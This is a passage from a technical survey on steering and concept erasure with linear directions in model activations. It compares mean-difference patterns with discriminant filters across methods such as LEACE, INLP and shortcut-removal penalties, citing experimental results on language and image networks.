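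Both properties take little compute to measure before any steering, and low values suggest that no fixed vector will work reliably. A detector's accuracy can't replace them. Braun found that, for poorly steerable behaviours, the groups overlapped along the mean difference but separated completely along the Fisher discriminant. Braun fitted the discriminant to 1,000 examples with 4,096 coordinates each and measured the separation on the same examples, so the result isn't evidence of a good detector.

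Directional agreement is also useful only for comparing behaviours that share a prompt format. Braun tried seven formats, some of which added an instruction or worked examples to each prompt. These additions made the differences within pairs agree much more closely but didn't clearly improve steering. A likely reason is that adding the same instruction to every positive prompt gives all the pairs a common difference, even if that difference has little to do with the behaviour.

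Vectors from different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 for the same behaviour, yet they steered about equally well on average. A behaviour therefore doesn't have a single pattern, since the mean difference depends on the prompts and on the token where the analyst records activations. Braun concludes that the model's representation of a behaviour limits steering more than the choice of training prompts does. The study is correlational and covers one model. It steers only with mean differences, so it can't show whether a filter would be more or less reliable.

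### The mean difference as a default

Patterns are a well-supported default for steering. The mean difference needs no covariance estimate, and it beat classifier weights or filters in most of the comparisons above. It is not optimal, though, and a filter sometimes works just as well. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown", a direction that mostly reflects the decision to decline a question, the filter was about as effective as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma and weaker only in LLaMA.

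Anyone who can measure the steering effect can therefore tune λ. They would adjust the strength of each candidate to give the same K, choose the best λ on one set of prompts, and check on another set that it still beats the mean difference. Accuracy on held-out examples is the wrong criterion for choosing λ because it would select the filter.

A filter can still help by deciding when to steer. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, steering with the "unknown" vector made models decline 18 to 44 percentage points more of the questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently. It also made them decline 1% to 7% of the questions they had answered correctly. Steering only on questions that a filter flagged increased abstention on the inconsistent errors more for the same loss of correct answers. The increase was 29 points with the filter and 25 without it in LLaMA, 25 and 12 in Qwen, and 17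 and 15 in Gemma. Qwen and Gemma each lost only four correct answers, so their comparisons are imprecise. In LLaMA, a simpler rule worked better than the filter: steer when the model is uncertain about the first token of its answer.

Herbster and colleagues make the same decision separately for each token. A logistic classifier scores every activation, and their two methods change only those on the wrong side of its decision boundary. Both methods restored honesty and compassion in models given malicious instructions, and they preserved general abilities better than adding a constant vector at every token. Both also push activations along the classifier's weight vector, but for most of these models and traits it pointed in nearly the same direction as the mean difference.

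## Removing a concept or a model's reliance on it

An analyst may want a concept to have no influence on a model's output. Erasure does this by changing the activations so that later layers can no longer recover the concept from them. The alternative is to train the model not to use the concept, which can leave the concept in the activations. In an example from Fel and colleagues, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender, but its score should stay the same if only the gender changes.

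### Projecting out one direction

The simplest form of erasure subtracts the part of each activation that lies along a direction u of length 1:

x′ = x − u (uᵀx)

Every input then has a score of zero along u, so a detector with the weights u stops working. Other linear detectors may still work. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can learn nothing about the concept if and only if the groups with and without it have the same average activation. Equal averages are enough because, for a convex loss such as squared error or the logistic loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score. Groups with the same average activation also have the same average score, so no linear classifier can do better than giving every input one fixed score.

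It is therefore enough to check what the projection does to the mean difference a:

a′ = a − u (uᵀa)

This is zero only if a is a multiple of u, so the projected direction has to be the pattern.

In the two-channel Gaussian example, the filter is (1, 2) and the pattern is (1, 0). Projecting out the filter leaves the combination 2x₁ − x₂. The groups' averages on it differ by 6 and its variance within a group is 5.43, so the groups are 2.57 standard deviations apart. The old detector is useless after this projection, but a refitted one is right 90% of the time, compared with 99% before. Projecting out the pattern leaves only channel 2, which has the same distribution in both groups, so a refitted classifier does no better than chance.

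### How LEACE uses both vectors

A more general form of erasure uses one vector to measure how much of the concept to remove and another for the direction of removal:

x′ = x − d gᵀ(x − μ), with gᵀd = 1

Here μ is the average of all activations. The new mean difference is a − d(gᵀa), which is zero only if d points along a. As Fel and colleagues note, the removal direction d must therefore be the pattern, but g is still free. Mean projection also uses the pattern for g, which gives the orthogonal projection above.

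LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, chooses g to change the activations as little as possible. With d = a, the average squared change is

‖a‖² gᵀ Cov(x) g

This is smallest, subject to gᵀa = 1, when g is proportional to the filter, Cov(x)⁻¹a. LEACE therefore measures the concept with the filter and removes it along the pattern.

LEACE is equivalent to whitening the activations, projecting out the mean difference, and undoing the whitening. The filter and pattern are the same direction in whitened coordinates, so an ordinary projection is optimal there. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that erasing along a steering vector equals LEACE in the special case where activations have zero mean and identity covariance.

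In the two-channel example, LEACE replaces channel 1 with −2x₂, the best linear estimate of channel 1's noise that can be made from channel 2. The table applies to groups of equal size.

| Method | New activation | Accuracy of a refitted linear classifier | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x₁, x₂) | 99% | 0 |
| Project out the filter | along (2, −1) | 90% | 0.53 |
| Project out the pattern | (0, x₂) | 50% | 3.27 |
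| LEACE | (−2x₂, x₂) | 50% | 2.67 |

The last two rows contain the same information, since x₂ can be read from either, so a newly fitted linear model would do equally well on both. The difference between them matters when the later layers stay fixed, because those layers were trained on activations in which channel 1 varies.

*LEACE* tested this on language models by erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer. It compared LEACE with SAL, an orthogonal projection that reduces to mean projection for a two-valued label. In LLaMA 7B, the average number of bits needed to predict a byte of text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Removing random directions had no effect. LEACE did less damage than SAL in all seven models. However, SAL also lacks LEACE's adjustment for the average activation, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

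Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can make activations longer. In early experiments, activations grew at some layers until the model produced invalid numbers. Using a weighted average of the LEACE matrix and the orthogonal projection fixed this. The average still erases the concept because both matrices map the mean difference to zero.

We can also choose g to protect a task. Erasure leaves the covariance between the activations and a task label y unchanged if g is at right angles to Cov(x, y). Such a g exists as long as the task and the concept have different patterns. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes SPLINCE, a method that preserves this covariance while linearly erasing the concept.

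### Removing filters one at a time

An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), removes filters. *Null It Out* (2020) notes that one projection is not enough, because other directions still carry part of the concept. INLP therefore trains a classifier, projects out its weights, and repeats this on what remains until new classifiers can no longer predict the concept. In the two-channel example, the second filter is (2, −1), and projecting it out removes what is left of both channels.

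In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) compared INLP with mean projection on 300-dimensional GloVe word vectors. They took the 7,500 words closest to "he" minus "she" and the 7,500 closest to its opposite. A single mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach the same level.

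The extra rounds also disturbed other properties of the vectors. Mean projection changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words (three per word), while the full 35 rounds of INLP changed 43.

INLP scored higher than mean projection on one test, but mostly because it left fewer dimensions, not because it removed more of the concept. The test measured how closely the similarity between word vectors matched human judgements of word similarity. The correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489 after 35 rounds of INLP, and only to 0.385 after mean projection. However, mean projection followed by 34 random projections gave an average of 0.478.

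Removing too much can also distort conclusions about what a network uses. *LEACE* repeated an experiment that erases 18 parts of speech from one layer of BERT, a language model, and measures how much worse it gets at predicting missing words. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, yet a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The damage with INLP was greatest at layer 6, which would suggest that BERT relies on parts of speech most there, but with LEACE it was small until layer 8 and greatest at layer 11.

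### What can survive linear erasure

A nonlinear classifier may still detect a concept when the classes have equal averages. After mean projection, a small neural network classified the GloVe words correctly 81.6% of the time, compared with 85.0% after INLP. Later layers of a network are also nonlinear, so they could recover a concept that linear classifiers can't.

A linear score can still be informative when its average is the same with and without the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that the guarantee covers convex losses, not AUROC, which depends on how the scores are ranked. Suppose every example without the concept scores 0, while 90% of those with it score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both averages are 0, but a cutoff at 0.5 classifies 95% of examples correctly if the groups are the same size.

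Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe the same weakness as sensitivity to outliers. They propose instead projecting out the difference between Tukey medians, a version of the median for many dimensions. This guarantees a minimum number of classification errors, but the minimum is low when there are many dimensions. With 7,500 words per group and 300 coordinates, it is only about 25 errors. Exact Tukey medians also take a lot of computation, so they recommend mean projection in practice.

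A correlated concept causes a further problem. Take the earlier case in which concept 2 occurs in 80% of examples with concept 1 and 20% of those without it, with directions at right angles and a noise variance of 0.01. The pattern for concept 1 is v₁ + 0.6 v₂. Projecting it out leaves, in the plane of the two concepts, the score

0.51 c₁ − 0.86 c₂ + noise

Its average is −0.17 whether concept 1 is present or absent, so the erasure has worked over the dataset as a whole. But among examples that match on concept 2, those with and without concept 1 are five standard deviations apart, and a linear classifier can detect concept 1 with 99.5% accuracy. LEACE has the same problem because it removes the same direction.

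This matters if concept 1 is gender and concept 2 is a profession. *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, then measured how much more often a classifier recognised the profession correctly for one gender than for the other. With the original profession classifier, erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier to the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again to 0.158. A likely reason is that erasing the overall gender difference doesn't remove gender differences within professions.

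*Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts overall erasure with a condition applied separately within each value of the task label. Haghighatkhah and colleagues similarly computed a gender difference within each of the 28 professions in the biographies. On BERT activations, mean projection then reduced the gap by 52%. INLP did better here, reducing it by 64% after 300 rounds, and profession accuracy was about the same.

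Estimation error also limits erasure. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, the mean difference estimated from 50 examples per group was typically 39° from the true one. Projecting out this estimate makes the group averages equal on those examples but leaves 63% of the true mean difference in new ones. With 500 examples per group, 24% remains. A fair test of erasure therefore needs a classifier trained and tested on examples that weren't used to compute the projection.

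### Training a model not to use a concept

Suppose a linear readout with weights u computes the model's output from an activation. Adding the concept's pattern a to the activation changes the output by uᵀa, so the output is unaffected exactly when u is at right angles to a. Penalizing (uᵀv)² during training pushes u toward this if the chosen direction v is the pattern.

If v is the filter, the readout can avoid the penalty and still use the concept. In the two-channel example, the readout (2, −1) is perpendicular to the filter (1, 2), so its penalty is zero. But the same combination detected the concept with 90% accuracy after the filter was projected out.

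Pahde and colleagues tested such a penalty on image networks that had learned shortcuts. They continued training each network for ten epochs (passes through the training images) while penalising the squared sensitivity

(∇h(x)ᵀ v)²

where h is the model's output and v is the direction for the shortcut. The shortcuts were the artificial timestamps in skin photographs and the extra brightness in hand X-rays described earlier. They compared the pattern with filters from four kinds of linear model and chose the strength of each penalty on validation data. The table gives accuracy on clean test images and on the same images with the shortcut added to all of them.

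| Network and shortcut | With shortcut: uncorrected | With shortcut: filters | With shortcut: pattern | Clean: uncorrected | Clean: filters | Clean: pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, timestamp | 0.28 | 0.30–0.37 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.80 |
| VGG16, brightness | 0.50 | 0.55–0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69–0.77 | 0.78 |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 0.54 | 0.54–0.60 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.82–0.84 | 0.76 |
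| ResNet18, brightness | 0.48 | 0.67–0.74 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.75 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.54–0.55 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

The pattern gave the best accuracy with the shortcut present in five of the six cases. Its advantage was largest for the timestamp in VGG16, where layer-wise relevance propagation attributed 62% of the prediction to the timestamp region before correction. Correction with the pattern reduced this share to 26%, while the filters reduced it only to 54–60%. In the other two networks, the pattern reduced this share by only two or three percentage points.

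The exception is brightness in ResNet18, where the pattern reached 0.67, logistic regression 0.74 and the support vector machine 0.73. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may be correlated with the shortcut's direction.

Correcting with the pattern can also reduce accuracy on clean images. For the timestamp in ResNet18, accuracy fell by 0.08 on clean images and rose by 0.19 on images with a timestamp, so the correction improves overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of the images have a timestamp. In EfficientNet-B0, correcting for brightness reduced accuracy on clean X-rays by 0.05.

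The benefits were smaller for shortcuts already in the skin photographs. For band-aids in VGG16, the pattern reduced the share of relevance on the band-aid from 0.51 to 0.31, while the filters left it between 0.43 and 0.50. Accuracy on images with a band-aid pasted in was 0.79 with the pattern and 0.76 to 0.78 with the filters. In EfficientNet-B0, which already barely relied on band-aids, the pattern lowered accuracy by 0.03 on both test sets.

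### When the labels can't separate the concepts

Fel and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the right concept and the shortcut predict the training labels equally well. They made a version of Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. All 2,066 training images showed landbirds on land or waterbirds on water, so a classifier could learn either the bird or the background. The test images showed each type of bird on both backgrounds. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

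They trained linear and nonlinear readouts on activations from DINOv2, an image network whose weights they kept fixed. The paired bird images described earlier supplied a background direction v. The penalty was the square of

(∇h(x)ᵀ v) (vᵀx)

which is the sensitivity multiplied by the amount of background in the activation.

Worst-group accuracy was about 90% for both readouts when v was the mean difference, and about 80% when v was the weights of a logistic classifier fitted to the same balanced images. Other runs on the same fixed network reached 94% or more with the mean difference, so the gap between the two directions is more informative than the exact accuracies. In those runs, three erasure methods (projecting out the background direction, LEACE and INLP) gave accuracy comparable to that of the penalties, so erasure can work as well as training if the only aim is to stop a readout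 from using the background.

### Predictivity and variance

To find out whether the mean difference was the best choice, Fel and colleagues used continuum regression, a method that Mervyn Stone and Rodney Brooks introduced in 1990. For a direction v of length 1, let V(v) = vᵀCov(x)v be the variance of activations along it. Let R²(v) be its predictivity, the squared correlation between the score vᵀx and the concept label. Continuum regression finds the direction that maximises

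R²(v) · V(v)^γ

The parameter γ sets the weight given to variance. At γ = 0, only predictivity matters, and the result is the Fisher discriminant. As γ grows without limit, the result approaches the first principal component, which depends only on variance.

The mean difference is the result at γ = 1. For groups of equal size,

R²(v) = (vᵀa)² / 4V(v)

Multiplying by V(v) cancels the variance and leaves (vᵀa)² / 4. This is largest when v points along a, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the mean difference maximises predictivity times variance.

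The two-channel example gives these values:

| Direction | Predictivity | Variance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, (1, 2) | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Pattern, (1, 0) | 0.69 | 3.27 | 2.25 |
| First principal component, (1, −0.10) | 0.68 | 3.30 | 2.23 |

The filter predicts the label best, but activations vary little along it. Fel and colleagues argue that a penalty works best on directions the readout would otherwise use, and that these have high variance. A penalty along the filter constrains directions with little variation, so the readout can still use the background through other directions.

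Between γ = 0 and γ = 1, continuum regression gives the same directions as the ridge family that Sadeghi and Becker used for steering. Setting the derivative to zero gives

v ∝ (Cov(x) + λI)⁻¹ a, with λ = γ V(v) / (1 − γ)

so λ goes from zero at the Fisher discriminant to infinity at the mean difference. Values of γ above 1 go past the mean difference, towards the principal component, which no positive λ can do.

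On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was lowest at the Fisher end, at about 61% for the linear readout and 63% for the nonlinear one. It rose quickly as γ increased and levelled off between γ = 1 and γ = 2. Moving slightly beyond the mean difference, to near γ = 1.5, improved the nonlinear readout by about 1.5 percentage points but did not improve the linear one. Accuracy then fell as the direction turned towards the principal component, where the penalty began to restrict variation unrelated to the background.

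Estimation error may account for part of the poor result at the Fisher end. Fel and colleagues computed these directions from 512 validation images, using activations with 384 coordinates. An inverse covariance estimated from so few images is unreliable, and the logistic classifier, which doesn't need one, did much better. A ridge penalty or more images would help separate this error from the effect of low variance. Estimation error is a less likely explanation for the plateau around the mean difference, because computing the mean difference requires no inverse.

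One direction may still be too few to remove a model's reliance on a concept. Fel and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and no other patient did. Its worst-group accuracy was 33%, compared with 56% after training on balanced data. Penalising the classifier's reliance on the mean difference between X-rays with and without a drain closed most of this gap. The difference varied between pairs of X-rays, and also penalising the seven main directions of that variation worked better still, perhaps because drains vary in side, course and position.
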